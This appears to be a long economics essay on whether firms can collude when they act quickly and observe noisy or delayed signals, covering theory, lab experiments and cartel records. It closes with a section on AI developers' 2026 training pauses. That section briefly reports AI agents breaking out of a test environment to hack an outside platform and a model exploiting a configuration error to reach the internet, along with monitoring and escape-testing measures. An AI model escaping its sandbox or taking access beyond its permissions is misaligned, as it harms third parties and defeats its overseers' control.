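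In their 2010 paper, Sannikov and Skrzypacz defend the assumption of constant variance on different grounds. Anyone watching a continuous signal can estimate its volatility precisely from even a short stretch. If cheating changed the volatility, the other players would notice almost immediately, rather than learning about it gradually. On this view, the theorem does not cover such markets. Whether secret overproduction makes prices in a given market more erratic is an empirical question, and a cartel that found such an effect would have a far better test for cheating than the price level.

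### Signals made of separate sales

A continuous price is an approximation, since firms see totals of individual sales. In *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) examined when this approximation is safe. They found that the outcomes players can sustain at high frequency depend on the probabilities of the underlying events and on how many events make up each signal. If each event can turn out only two ways, players can sustain the same outcomes as in the continuous-time game. Other kinds of events can add up to the same sort of continuous signal but support different outcomes.

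One possible reason is that cheating can change the variance of the signal as well as its average. Suppose each event is equally likely to add 1 to the signal or subtract 1. If cheating raises the chance of a subtraction to 51 percent, the average falls by 0.02 but the variance barely moves, from 1 to 0.9996. Now suppose an event normally leaves the signal unchanged half the time, and adds or subtracts 1 a quarter of the time each. If cheating raises the chance of an addition to 30 percent and of a subtraction to 32 percent, leaving a 38 percent chance of no change, the average again falls by 0.02, but the variance rises by about 24 percent. Both kinds of cheating would be equally hard to detect from the average alone, but a firm that also tracked the variance could detect the second far more easily.

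An economist applying the theorem to a real market therefore needs to know how overproduction affects transactions, as well as whether sales are frequent and individually small. The continuous model is a reasonable guide if overproduction only makes ordinary low prices slightly more common. But if it also changes the mix of transactions, for example by producing more large orders and more cancellations, fast-moving firms may be able to collude even where the theorem suggests they can't.

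## How slower moves and batched reports restore cooperation

Firms that watch a gradually moving price may be able to learn more before they next act by moving less often, or by receiving prices later and in larger batches. Neither change makes one day's price more informative about that day's cheating. If the firms could see each other's output, both changes would only delay retaliation. In the duopoly, where they can't, the changes can restore most of the profit from collusion.

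Pearce and colleagues found that patient partners with noisy signals cooperate less easily when either the period or the reporting lag gets shorter. Unlike a lower interest rate, both changes break the evidence into smaller pieces, and the partners have to act on each piece as it arrives. Impatient partners can still benefit from more speed, since a distant punishment hardly deters them.

### How one punishment deters many deviations

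Shorter periods weaken the evidence. Faster reports also harm cooperation, even though the partners eventually learn the same things either way. Partners who don't yet know how they are doing have to behave well for the whole time they are waiting, and faster reports shorten that wait.

Suppose two partners receive a good or bad result for each month's work. The result is bad 20 percent of the time if both work and 60 percent of the time if one shirks. A partner gains 1 by shirking for a month. If the partners see each result immediately, the penalty for a bad one must be 2.5 to deter shirking, because shirking raises the probability of a bad result by 40 percentage points. Partners who always work still incur this penalty in a fifth of months, so each loses an average of 0.5 a month to false alarms.

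Now suppose they see three months' results together and punish only if all three are bad, as in the scheme that Pearce and colleagues construct. If one partner shirks for one month, the chance of three bad results rises from 0.8 to 2.4 percent, so the penalty must be 62.5. Ignoring discounting, this is how the penalty affects a partner who shirks for longer:

| Months of shirking | Chance of three bad results | Gain from shirking | Increase in expected penalty |
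|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 3 | 13 |

A penalty just large enough to deter one month of shirking is more than enough to deter two or three, because each month of shirking triples the chance of punishment and so raises it by more than the month before. Honest partners' expected loss from false alarms is 0.8 percent of 62.5, or 0.5, but they now bear it once a quarter instead of once a month, which cuts the total by two-thirds.

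Longer batches reduce this loss further, and very patient partners can come close to full efficiency. But the required penalty grows very quickly with the length of the batch. A twelve-month batch would need a penalty equal to the gain from about 120 million months of shirking, and partners can't lose more than their relationship is worth.

The scheme also works badly with gradual news. Rahman points out that it becomes too lenient when players act frequently and the noise is Brownian. A day's price is almost as likely to be below its expected level when both firms collude as when one cheats, so the probability that prices fall below it on all 90 days in a quarter is about one in 10²⁷. No feasible punishment could deter cheating if it were this unlikely. Firms with gradual news have to test the average over the batch instead.

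Reports don't have to arrive in batches for a lag to help. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, study a firm that sells to a new customer every period and can secretly save effort. Customers learn the quality of each past product only after a delay. If the firm earns 1 per period when it makes an effort and customers buy, the best payoff for a sufficiently patient firm is

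1 − [1/(1 + E)] × G/(q/p − 1),

provided this is positive. G is the gain from saving effort for one period, and p and q are the probabilities of a bad product with high and low effort. E is the expected wait, with discounting, before any new report about quality arrives.

With the probabilities from the partnership and a G of 1, false alarms reduce the firm's payoff by half if customers learn about quality immediately, but only by about a quarter if every report is one period late. In the equilibrium with the smaller loss, customers stop buying only after two consecutive bad reports, and this threat keeps the firm honest in both periods.

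Unpredictable lags help less than predictable ones. Suppose half of all reports arrive immediately and half arrive two periods late, so the average lag is still one period. The average wait for the first new report is then only 0.75 periods, because a report on a later product may arrive first, and the patient firm earns about 0.71 instead of 0.75.

### The slower of two frequencies

In the basic duopoly, firms see a new price each time they choose their output. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also consider firms that move at one frequency and observe prices at another, and find that the slower frequency determines how much the firms can collude.

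If firms see prices more often than they can act, the extra prices only improve their estimate of the average. A firm that sets output monthly learns as much about what its rival did that month from the average of 30 daily prices as from the 30 prices themselves.

Firms that can move faster than prices arrive have more ways to cheat, but they don't gain from the extra ones. A firm that gets price reports quarterly and can change its output daily learns nothing during the quarter that would give it a reason to do so, and varying output without a reason lowers its profit. That last claim assumes concavity, meaning that the marginal revenue from a firm's residual demand (the demand left after its rival's sales) falls as the firm produces more.

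The running example satisfies this condition. If B produces 1/4, A earns 0.125 by producing a steady 1/4. If A alternates between 1/8 and 3/8, the average price over the quarter has the same distribution, but A's average profit is only about 0.109. For every uneven plan, some steady output carries the same risk of a price war and earns more. The firms therefore need to deter only steady overproduction, just as if they could move only once a quarter.

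The table applies the earlier formulas to firms that set output daily but learn prices less often. The figures are rough calculations with an interest rate of 10 percent and σ = 0.03.

| How often the firms learn prices | Upper bound on profit per firm | Share of the gain from full collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | about 0.111 | almost none |
| Weekly | 0.115 | 25% |
| Monthly | 0.119 | 55% |
| Quarterly | 0.121 | 71% |
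| Yearly | 0.123 | 84% |

With quarterly reports, each firm can therefore earn at most about 0.121, compared with 0.111 in the one-shot equilibrium and 0.125 under full collusion. The firms can still earn about 0.120 each if the price war they threaten is a permanent return to Cournot output rather than zero profit.

The rule assumes that the firms learn nothing between reports. This is hard to arrange in a market like the running example, where a firm could divide its daily revenue by its output to find the price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz suggest that a third party might collect the market data and release it infrequently, but that party would have to be the firms' only source of that data.

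### A survey that prices do not predict

An independent source of information avoids this difficulty. Sannikov and Skrzypacz suppose that the firms see prices continuously and that an independent agency publishes an industry survey at fixed intervals. The survey measures total output with errors that are unrelated to the random shocks in the price. The firms can then ignore prices and start a price war only after a bad survey result.

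The plan to judge two days' prices together failed because each firm could infer from a good first price that it was probably safe. With the survey, good prices don't make a good result more likely, because both firms already expect each other to keep to the agreement and can't learn anything about the survey's errors from the prices. A survey that only averaged the market prices would fail, since firms could predict its result by watching those prices.

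The survey must also be infrequent, because it no longer helps the firms if it appears more and more often as they move faster. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give the example of an input that both firms use. Its market price might reveal their total output, but it would move as continuously as the price of their own product.

### Colluding in alternate quarters

A reporting lag can restore collusion even if information arrives as a continuous stream. Suppose that the firms can change output at any moment and see every price, but always exactly three months late. Sannikov and Skrzypacz construct an equilibrium for this kind of market by dividing time into segments as long as the lag:

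1. In the first quarter, both firms restrict output. The prices they see come from the previous quarter, so they learn nothing about how the current one is going.
2. In the second quarter, both firms produce the Cournot amount. The first quarter's prices now arrive day by day, but it is too late to change the output that produced them. Neither firm has a reason to deviate in the meantime, since Cournot output is already its best response.
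3. At the end of the second quarter, the firms average the prices from the first. If the average is acceptable, they collude again in the third quarter. If it is too low, they start a price war.

This turns the continuous game into one with quarterly moves, except that the firms collude only every other quarter. In the running example, each firm can earn roughly 0.119 to 0.121 in the collusive quarters, depending on how harshly the firms punish, and 0.111 in the others, for an average of about 0.115 or 0.116. Sannikov and Skrzypacz use the construction to show that some collusion is possible with a lag, and they don't claim it is the best the firms can do.

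The firms could probably do better by also colluding in the even quarters. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, propose dividing a repeated game into "threads", so that what players do in one thread never depends on what happened in another. In the duopoly, the odd quarters could form one thread and the even quarters another. News about the first quarter would arrive during the second but affect output only from the third onward. The firms could then run the same scheme in both threads and earn about 0.12 all year.

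Fudenberg and colleagues use threads to study, more generally, whether cooperation requires players to see signals immediately. In their model, each signal reaches different players at different, random times, and no player knows what the others have seen. If every signal arrives within K periods, the players can use K + 1 threads. By the time a thread comes round again, everyone has seen its previous results, so within that thread the players can use any equilibrium that would work without lags if rounds were K + 1 periods apart. Therefore, if players can sustain certain payoffs without lags at every discount factor close enough to 1, they can also sustain them with lags if they are patient enough.

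When some signals may take much longer to arrive or never arrive at all, Fudenberg and colleagues space the threads far enough apart that everyone has probably seen the relevant signals before anyone reacts to them. They prove that patient players can still cooperate in two settings. In the first, two players receive signals that are almost perfectly accurate when they arrive. In the second, the signals are noisier, but the players can tell each other what they have seen. Every signal must also carry a date so that players know which period it concerns.

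Their result shows that a lag does little harm to patient players, but not that it helps. Threads made of single days would not restore collusion in the fast-moving duopoly, because each thread would still rely on one day's uninformative price. The quarterly scheme works because the firms judge a whole quarter at once.

Batched reports can also help by giving all firms the news at the same time. Fudenberg and Olszewski (2011), in *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal*, consider a seller and a series of customers who check the same signal at slightly different moments. If the signal consists of separate bad events, the timing gap has no effect in the limit, because everyone soon learns whether an event has happened. But if the signal moves gradually, the gap can lower the best payoff that trigger strategies achieve. A player who sees a signal close to the cutoff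 can't tell whether the other player saw it just above or just below, so the two may disagree about whether to start the punishment. A single report that everyone receives at once removes this uncertainty.

### When a lag is too long

While the firms wait for a report, a firm that cheats keeps its extra profit. To separate the effect of delay from the effect of noise, suppose that reports show each firm's output perfectly but arrive late.

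If the firms rely on Friedman's threat, the earlier calculation applies with the lag in place of the period length. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a firm that cheats loses about 35 times what it gains if the lag is a quarter, but only 1.4 times if the lag is five years. If the lag exceeds about 6.4 years, cheating pays even though the rival is certain to find out.

This limit depends on the profit from cheating and the interest rate. If cheating were ten times as profitable and the collusive gain stayed the same, the limit would fall to about ten months. In the original example, it would be about 15 months at an interest rate of 50 percent. A lag helps when the signal is noisy and one firm can't gain much before the report arrives, but it hurts when the signal is already clear or a short period of cheating is very profitable.

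### Why firms would secretly choose to be fast

Sannikov and Skrzypacz also consider firms that can choose their own Δ, at no cost, before they start to compete. If each firm can easily observe the other's choice, both choose an intermediate Δ in the most profitable equilibrium. For example, they could openly buy equipment that takes a month to adjust.

If firms choose Δ in secret, each picks the smallest value it can, because being able to react to prices can't hurt a firm as long as its rival doesn't know. Both firms reason this way, so collusion breaks down.

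If firms can move at any moment and secretly choose how often and how late they see prices, each will also want to see them continuously and without delay. Agreeing to wait for the quarterly report is therefore not enough. The firms must also be able to verify that neither looks at prices early, or use data that neither can get before the report comes out.

### Keeping the firms uninformed while they watch prices

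In *The Power of Communication*, Rahman presents two ways for firms to collude, which he calls secret monitoring and infrequent coordination, in the setting where Sannikov and Skrzypacz had argued that collusion was impossible. Neither requires slowing the firms' moves or delaying the price. Both need communication, but not side payments in cash.

In secret monitoring, a mediator occasionally tells one player to defect, and the players' payments depend on these hidden instructions and the next signal. A second 2014 paper by Rahman gives an example in which each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does, while a lone defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. In this example, a gradual signal rises faster when more players cooperate. Without a mediator, players who rely on such a signal may be unable to earn a joint payoff above 1 when they move very often.

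Suppose the mediator tells each player to defect 5 percent of the time. If both obey, each earns 0.95 on average. The payment that keeps them obedient is

r√Δ / (μ × d),

where μ is the 5 percent chance of being told to defect and d is how much faster the signal rises in a year with one cooperator than with none, measured in standard deviations of a year's noise. With daily moves, an interest rate of 10 percent and a d of 4, the payment is about 0.026, on a scale where earning 1 forever counts as 1. If the mediator tests the players only a tenth as often, they earn 0.995 each, but the payment rises to 0.26. The players therefore have to be more patient to afford rarer tests.

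Infrequent coordination applies when firms can't tell who disobeyed and have to rely on costly punishments. In Rahman's scheme, the mediator punishes a firm if its hidden score is above a threshold at the end of a block of time. The score moves in small steps. When the price falls, the mediator tosses a fair coin to decide whether firm A's score goes up or down. When the price rises, it tosses a biased coin, which favors a step up if firm B was secretly told to produce an unusual amount and a step down otherwise.

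These biases cancel out on average if A obeys. If A overproduces, price rises become less common by an amount that depends on what B was told to produce, so the biases no longer cancel and A's score tends to climb. With the running example's linear demand, the biases would still cancel even if A overproduced.

As in the three-month batch, longer blocks help because one punishment deters cheating throughout the block. The threshold rises in proportion to the block's length, but the random variation in the score rises only with the square root of that length. A block four times as long therefore puts the threshold twice as many standard deviations away, so obedient firms reach it far less often. A firm that has already cheated is closer to the threshold, where further cheating is riskier, so it has no reason to continue. By Rahman's formula, doubling an already long block roughly halves the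 profit that very patient firms lose to punishments.

However, longer blocks also need much harsher punishments. If the threshold is three standard deviations away, making the block four times as long multiplies the required punishment by more than a million. Rahman's result that firms can come close to full collusion therefore holds as the interest rate approaches zero. At ordinary interest rates, firms may have to settle for much shorter blocks and less profit.

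The mediator is an idealization. Rahman doesn't equate it with any real organization, but he sees trade associations as part of a communication system that could perform some of its functions. He also uses his model to explain why some cartels appear to let cheating go unpunished, which defendants' lawyers sometimes cite as evidence that a cartel was ineffective. If firms wait until the end of each block to decide whether to retaliate, they will let many suspicious prices pass, and some apparent cheating may be a firm following a secret instruction.

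## What laboratory experiments and cartel records show

Cartels are illegal, so economists rarely get data on what members knew about each other or how quickly they could react. The experimental paper *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* adds that real markets differ in many ways that researchers can't observe, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one condition. In a laboratory, researchers can set the period length, the noise and the profits.

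### A noisy duopoly in the laboratory

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (*Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, 2019) tested the prediction that collusion is easiest at an intermediate period length. They used the small market from their 2012 paper, where firms produce 3 or 4 units. In theory, these firms can collude only if they fix output for two periods at a time, rather than one or three.

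The experiment had 18 sessions at Tilburg University, with 16 participants in each. Each participant faced only one block length and played the game seven times, each time with a new partner. After each block, the computer ended the game with a probability of about 10, 18 or 26 percent, depending on the block's length. This random ending replaces the interest rate, since players care less about future profit if the game may stop before they earn it. Participants saw the price in each period but never learned their partner's output.

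Participants also played for real money. They could expect about €10 in total if they always earned the one-shot profit, and about €29 if they always colluded with a willing partner.

In half of the sessions, participants couldn't communicate. In the other half, each pair could exchange text messages for two minutes before their game began.

| | One-period blocks | Two-period blocks | Three-period blocks |
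|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | | | |
| Low output, all periods | 28% | 24% | 23% |
| Low output, first period | 34% | 25% | 26% |
| Periods of joint cooperation before anyone cheated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Messages before the game** | | | |
| Low output, all periods | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Low output, first period | 89% | 86% | 79% |
| Periods of joint cooperation before anyone cheated | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

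Without messages, block length made no significant difference. Participants chose the low output only about a quarter of the time, and did so less often as they gained experience.

Participants did respond to prices. Those who had been cooperating by producing 3 units tended to stop after a low price, and those who had been producing 4 didn't return to 3 after a high one. Bigoni and colleagues suspected that the pairs had failed to coordinate. Producing 4 units forever is an equilibrium at every block length, so a participant who doubts that the partner will cooperate has no reason to try, even where collusion is possible. Because the theorem covers only how much firms can achieve, the failure to collude in these sessions doesn't contradict it, but doesn't support it either.

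### What two minutes of messages changed

Messages roughly tripled cooperation at every block length, and small differences appeared between block lengths. Partners' initial run of cooperation lasted about twice as long with two-period blocks as with the others, a statistically significant difference in a simple comparison. Overall cooperation was also highest with two-period blocks, but only by four to eight percentage points, which is not significant in the same kind of test.

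Chance differences in game length complicate both comparisons. In the sessions with messages, games averaged about 17 periods with two-period blocks, about 10 with one-period blocks and about 12 with three-period blocks. Longer games give cooperation more time to break down, which lowers the average cooperation rate, but they also allow longer unbroken runs of cooperation.

After Bigoni and colleagues control for the length of each game, the overall cooperation rate is highest with two-period blocks. It is 11 percentage points lower with one-period blocks and 13 points lower with three-period blocks, and both differences are now significant. The evidence on initial cooperation weakens, because the difference between one-period and two-period blocks is no longer significant and the difference between two-period and three-period blocks is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence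 that cooperation peaks at two-period blocks therefore comes mainly from the overall rate.

The participants' messages give some insight into why they behaved as they did. Two graduate students independently classified all 504 conversations without knowing the block length. More than 90 percent of the conversations contained an agreement on what to produce. Two other kinds of message were most common with one-period blocks, where false alarms should do the most harm:

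| Share of conversations containing | One-period blocks | Two-period blocks | Three-period blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to punish cheating | 40% | 21% | 19% |
| Discussion of leniency | 19% | 10% | 5% |

Bigoni and colleagues define leniency as waiting for more evidence before punishing a low price. In one conversation, a participant with one-period blocks planned to switch to 4 units whenever the price fell below 5. The partner correctly objected that this would happen easily, since the price would have fallen below 5 in about 22 percent of periods even if both had cooperated.

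Pairs that discussed leniency cooperated for longer before anyone cheated. The estimated difference was 1.6 periods with one-period blocks and 8.2 periods with two-period blocks, but there was no significant effect with three-period blocks. These are correlations, and these pairs may have been more committed to cooperating anyway. Still, the messages suggest that many participants understood the danger of reacting too quickly to noise.

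In theory, a promise to be patient shouldn't solve this problem, because a partner who expects patience can exploit it. Participants still cooperated about 70 percent of the time with one-period blocks and 66 percent with three-period blocks, though no collusive equilibrium exists in either case. This may be because the theory only narrowly rules out collusion in this market, especially with one-period blocks, so even a slight reluctance to break a promise could lead a participant to cooperate. Explicit promises were associated with longer cooperation at every block length.

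Bigoni and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the theorem affects behavior, but much less than communication does. Messages raised cooperation by more than 40 percentage points, several times the largest difference between block lengths. They acknowledge that the incentives may have differed too little across the three block lengths to produce strong effects. A market in which frequent moves made collusion much less attractive would test the theorem more fairly, but the chance of the game ending after each block would then also have to vary more.

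The experiment also did not test the reporting lag. Participants received one price per period in every session, and only the time between their decisions changed. Bigoni and colleagues suggest holding that time fixed while varying how often information arrives, and comparing gradual signals with sudden good or bad news.

### When players can see each other's moves

Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) studied fast reactions without noise. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each player earned points at a rate of 10 if both cooperated, and 4 or 8, depending on the version, if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the defector earned points at a rate of 14 or 18, also depending on the version.

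In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and saw their partner's choice almost instantly. The median pair cooperated for 89 percent of the minute. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into eight rounds and showed players their partner's choice only at the end of each, the median fell to 25 percent. When players made a single choice for the whole minute, the median was zero.

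In the experiment, players typically cooperated until the last few seconds, without exchanging messages and even though everyone knew exactly when the game would end. According to the usual argument, a known ending should destroy cooperation, because each player wants to defect just before the partner does, and both keep moving their planned defection earlier until neither cooperates at all.

Friedman and Oprea explain this with the time τ that a player needs to react, measured as a fraction of the game. Suppose each player earns 10 points from full cooperation and 4 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 18. A player who plans to cooperate until the partner defects loses at most 12τ points compared with the best possible plan. The median reaction took about 0.6 seconds, so τ was about 0.01 and the loss was at most about 0.12 points. With eight rounds, the loss could reach 1.5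 points. Players willing to give up a tiny gain can therefore cooperate for almost the whole game if they react fast enough.

For a particular family of such near-equilibria, Friedman and Oprea predict that the median pair cooperates for a fraction 1 − 4.24τ of the game. They developed this explanation after seeing their first results, so they tested it in new sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds per minute. Cooperation never got started with two or four rounds per minute. With shorter rounds it increased, staying close to the predicted line, and with 60 it was near the level of the continuous game.

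More flexibility greatly increased cooperation when players saw each other's actions, but it had no significant effect in Bigoni and colleagues' noisy duopoly when players couldn't exchange messages. Different payoffs probably don't explain the contrast. On Friedman and Oprea's scale, the noisy duopoly would pay a lone defector 16.7 and two defectors 3.3 each, which makes defecting slightly less tempting than in their version that pays 18 and 4. But the experiments differ in other ways, including how the game ends and how many decisions players make. A cleaner test would vary both speed and noise in the same experiment.

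### What happens as the signal gets noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, kept the timing fixed and changed only the noise. Pairs of students at Ohio State University played a repeated game. In each period, they earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player 15. After each period, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing.

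In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, players saw a noisy number instead of their partner's choice. The number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. Players learned their earnings only when the game ended, so the number was their only evidence of what their partner had done. The noise had a standard deviation of about 1.4 times β, the parameter the experimenters used to control it.

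The earlier formula for false alarms shows how much cooperation the theory allows. A player gains 3 points by defecting on a cooperating partner. With this kind of noise, defection makes every signal below 18 more likely by the same factor, e^(2/β), and no signal provides stronger evidence. A punishment just large enough to deter defection therefore costs each player at least

3/(e^(2/β) − 1)

points per period in false alarms. Cooperation is worth only 9 points per period more than mutual defection. When β is 4, false alarms cost about 4.6 points and leave 49 percent of the gain. When β is 10, they would cost more than 13 points, so cooperation isn't worthwhile.

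The table compares these limits with what players earned, both as shares of the gain from full cooperation. The limits match those that Aoyagi and Fréchette calculate. Aoyagi and Fréchette exclude the earliest games, when players were still learning. They also ran two comparison treatments, one in which players saw their partner's choice but changed partners every period, and one in which players kept the same partner but received no signal.

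| Treatment | Most the theory allows | What players earned |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 85% |
| β = 1 | 95% | 77% |
| β = 4 | 49% | 70% |
| β = 10 | 0% | 47% |
| New partner every period | 0% | 42% |
| No signal | 0% | 27% |

Players earned less as noise increased, and the drop was statistically significant at each step from no noise to β = 10. As the theory suggests, players cooperated more as they gained experience where a cooperative equilibrium existed, and less where it didn't.

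But the decline was much more gradual than in theory. Players earned less than the limit when there was little noise and more when there was a lot. Part of the excess comes from the measure, since a pair in which only one player cooperates still earns about 61 percent of the joint gain. Players also cooperated when, in theory, they had no reason to, as people often do in one-shot games.

In most treatments, the players' behavior fitted a simple rule of cooperating if the latest signal was above a threshold and defecting if it was below. Unlike the permanent punishment used to calculate the limit, this rule lets players return to cooperation after a single good signal.

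A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), compared perfect information with noisy signals that both players saw and noisy signals that each saw privately. Players cooperated in all three cases. They used more lenient strategies when the signals were noisy, which reduced the harm from the noise. Bigoni and colleagues' participants discussed the same adjustment in their messages.

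These experiments support only part of the argument that collusion fails when firms act quickly. They show that noise makes cooperation harder, which matters because shorter periods make each price noisier. But Aoyagi and Fréchette didn't change how often players moved, and their results suggest that people tolerate more noise than the theory allows.

There is even less evidence on delayed information. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that Cason and Khan (1999) compared immediate with delayed information about past contributions to a shared project and found no significant difference in how much people contributed. The information was perfectly accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether waiting helps people average out noise.

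### How the lysine cartel changed its monitoring

In the early 1990s, a handful of firms produced almost all synthetic lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, and they conspired to raise its price. Investigators learned an unusual amount about the conspiracy because an executive at one member, the American firm Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), secretly helped the FBI record the cartel's meetings.

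Sannikov and Skrzypacz use the cartel to motivate their theorem. The members first set a target price and watched whether the market price stayed near it, but this failed. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed ADM for low prices. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers" and that they should look for a solution. ADM was in fact overproducing, but the other members couldn't prove it from the price.

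The lysine cartel had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its allotment would have to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this removed two of the conditions for their theorem, because the firms now received information in monthly batches and could tell who had cheated. The purchases also served as transfers, so the cartel didn't need to set a new target price and threaten a price war if the market fell below it, as in Green and Porter's model.

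Other details of the lysine market fit the theory. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) explains that demand for synthetic lysine depended on the prices of soybeans, which contain lysine, and cereals, which contain too little. Feed makers used computers to find the cheapest recipe and quickly changed how much lysine they bought when these prices moved. A fall in the lysine price could therefore come from either cheaper soybeans or a rival's secret sales.

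The case still doesn't prove the theorem, because the cartel introduced monthly reports and company-level figures at the same time, and it is unclear which of them mattered. Harrington and Skrzypacz's model of observed sales explains why company-level figures help, and the explanation doesn't depend on how quickly firms act. If knowing who had cheated was enough, the cartel might have done just as well with weekly figures.

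The target price may have failed because the firms hadn't settled how to divide sales after ADM's arrival, rather than because they couldn't interpret a noisy price. According to the Commission, ADM's new plant roughly doubled the world's capacity to produce lysine, so ADM had good reason to fight for a large share of the market and the older firms had good reason to resist. Communication is less likely to explain the change, since the members were already talking to each other when the target price failed.

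The move from prices to quantities was also fairly gradual. In February 1991, before ADM joined, the three established Asian producers met to fix the price and agreed to keep their exports within the previous year's quantities. The decision's first article, reproduced on the legal website LawPlayer, dates ADM's part in the cartel from June 1992 and condemns agreements on prices and sales volumes as well as the exchange of individual sales figures.

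### What other cartels monitored

The lysine cartel's methods were not unusual. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reviews about 20 European Commission decisions and finds that cartels monitored prices and, more importantly, sales. In some cartels, members also compensated one another through purchases. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that other cartels it investigated used score sheets and compensation schemes like the lysine cartel's.

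The Joint Executive Committee, the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, inspired Green and Porter's model of price wars. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that even this cartel collected figures on its members' market shares. A sugar cartel went further, restricting the contracts its members could offer and secretly investigating suspected cheating. Restricting contracts limits how quickly a firm can change its behavior, and an investigation can identify the cheater.

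These records show that cartels often choose the kind of information they need according to the theory. The records are weaker evidence that cartels fail without it. Researchers know most about cartels that authorities caught, and cartels that collect detailed sales figures may leave more evidence. A group that relied only on market prices and soon gave up might never appear in the records. The same is true of a group that colluded successfully without meeting. Even firms that act slowly also have reason to exchange sales figures, because the figures make cheating easier to detect.

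The railroad cartel also fits the theory of price wars only partly. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, Ellison (1994) found that the railroads' conduct was close to full collusion and that certain signals made price wars more likely. But the estimated punishments were too weak to deter cheating, and he found evidence of secret price cuts, which shouldn't occur in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

### Fast pricing in the field

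Friedman and Oprea describe a computerized system called ATPCO, introduced in the early 1990s, that let American airlines change their own fares and monitor their rivals' fares faster. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

The airlines could see the fares their rivals published, so this case resembles Friedman and Oprea's experiment and doesn't test the duopoly theorem. We also can't separate the effect of faster price changes from that of better information, because the airlines gained both at the same time.

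The same distinction applies to pricing algorithms. If a seller's software checks rivals' posted prices every few minutes, and the seller can trust that customers pay those prices, it can observe undercutting directly. Faster software then shortens the time in which a rival can profit from undercutting, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result gives no reason to expect collusion to fail. If sellers offer private discounts or set a different price for each customer, posted prices reveal much less. A seller might then notice only that its own sales have fallen, as in Stigler's model of secret price cuts, and faster software would not help it determine whether a rival or weak demand was responsible.

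## How fast AI developers change training and how late outsiders learn of it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down in developing its most powerful models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Companies that promise to slow down may be tempted to train in secret while their rivals hold back, much as the duopolists are tempted to overproduce. To compare the two situations, we need to know how quickly a developer can change its training, how long outsiders take to learn of it, and how much they can infer in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, so we now have some dates to use as evidence.

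### How quickly developers stop and restart

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, such as writing working code, and training strengthens whatever behavior succeeds. Models often use software tools during training and testing, so a security failure can affect the outside world.

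CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and expand monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28, while smaller-scale training continued.

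The second pause was shorter but broader. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that this was 11 days after the pause began, so it began on September 20.

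Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities on July 23 and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. UA.News adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

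These pauses lasted from 11 days to six weeks or more, but a developer can change training much faster. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, automated systems should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false positive. A training run could therefore stop about an hour after the systems detect a possible problem. This is a target, and Help Net Security doesn't report how often OpenAI meets it.

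Restarting took longer because OpenAI first wanted to make its systems safer. Before October 1, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The 11 days reflect how long these repairs took. A developer that secretly broke a promise to pause could skip this work, so the shortest possible period length Δ is probably much smaller.

Automation also lets researchers start new work more quickly. In OpenAI's research organization, agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company's Astra model could take a paper or an idea, run the experiments and return the results, according to a TIME report cited in 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*. The same task used to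 take a researcher a week.

### What takes longer to change

AI developers can't expand their computing capacity quickly. Large data centers usually take a year or more to build, and companies order advanced chips well before they need them. Pretraining is also slow, and UA.News describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model.

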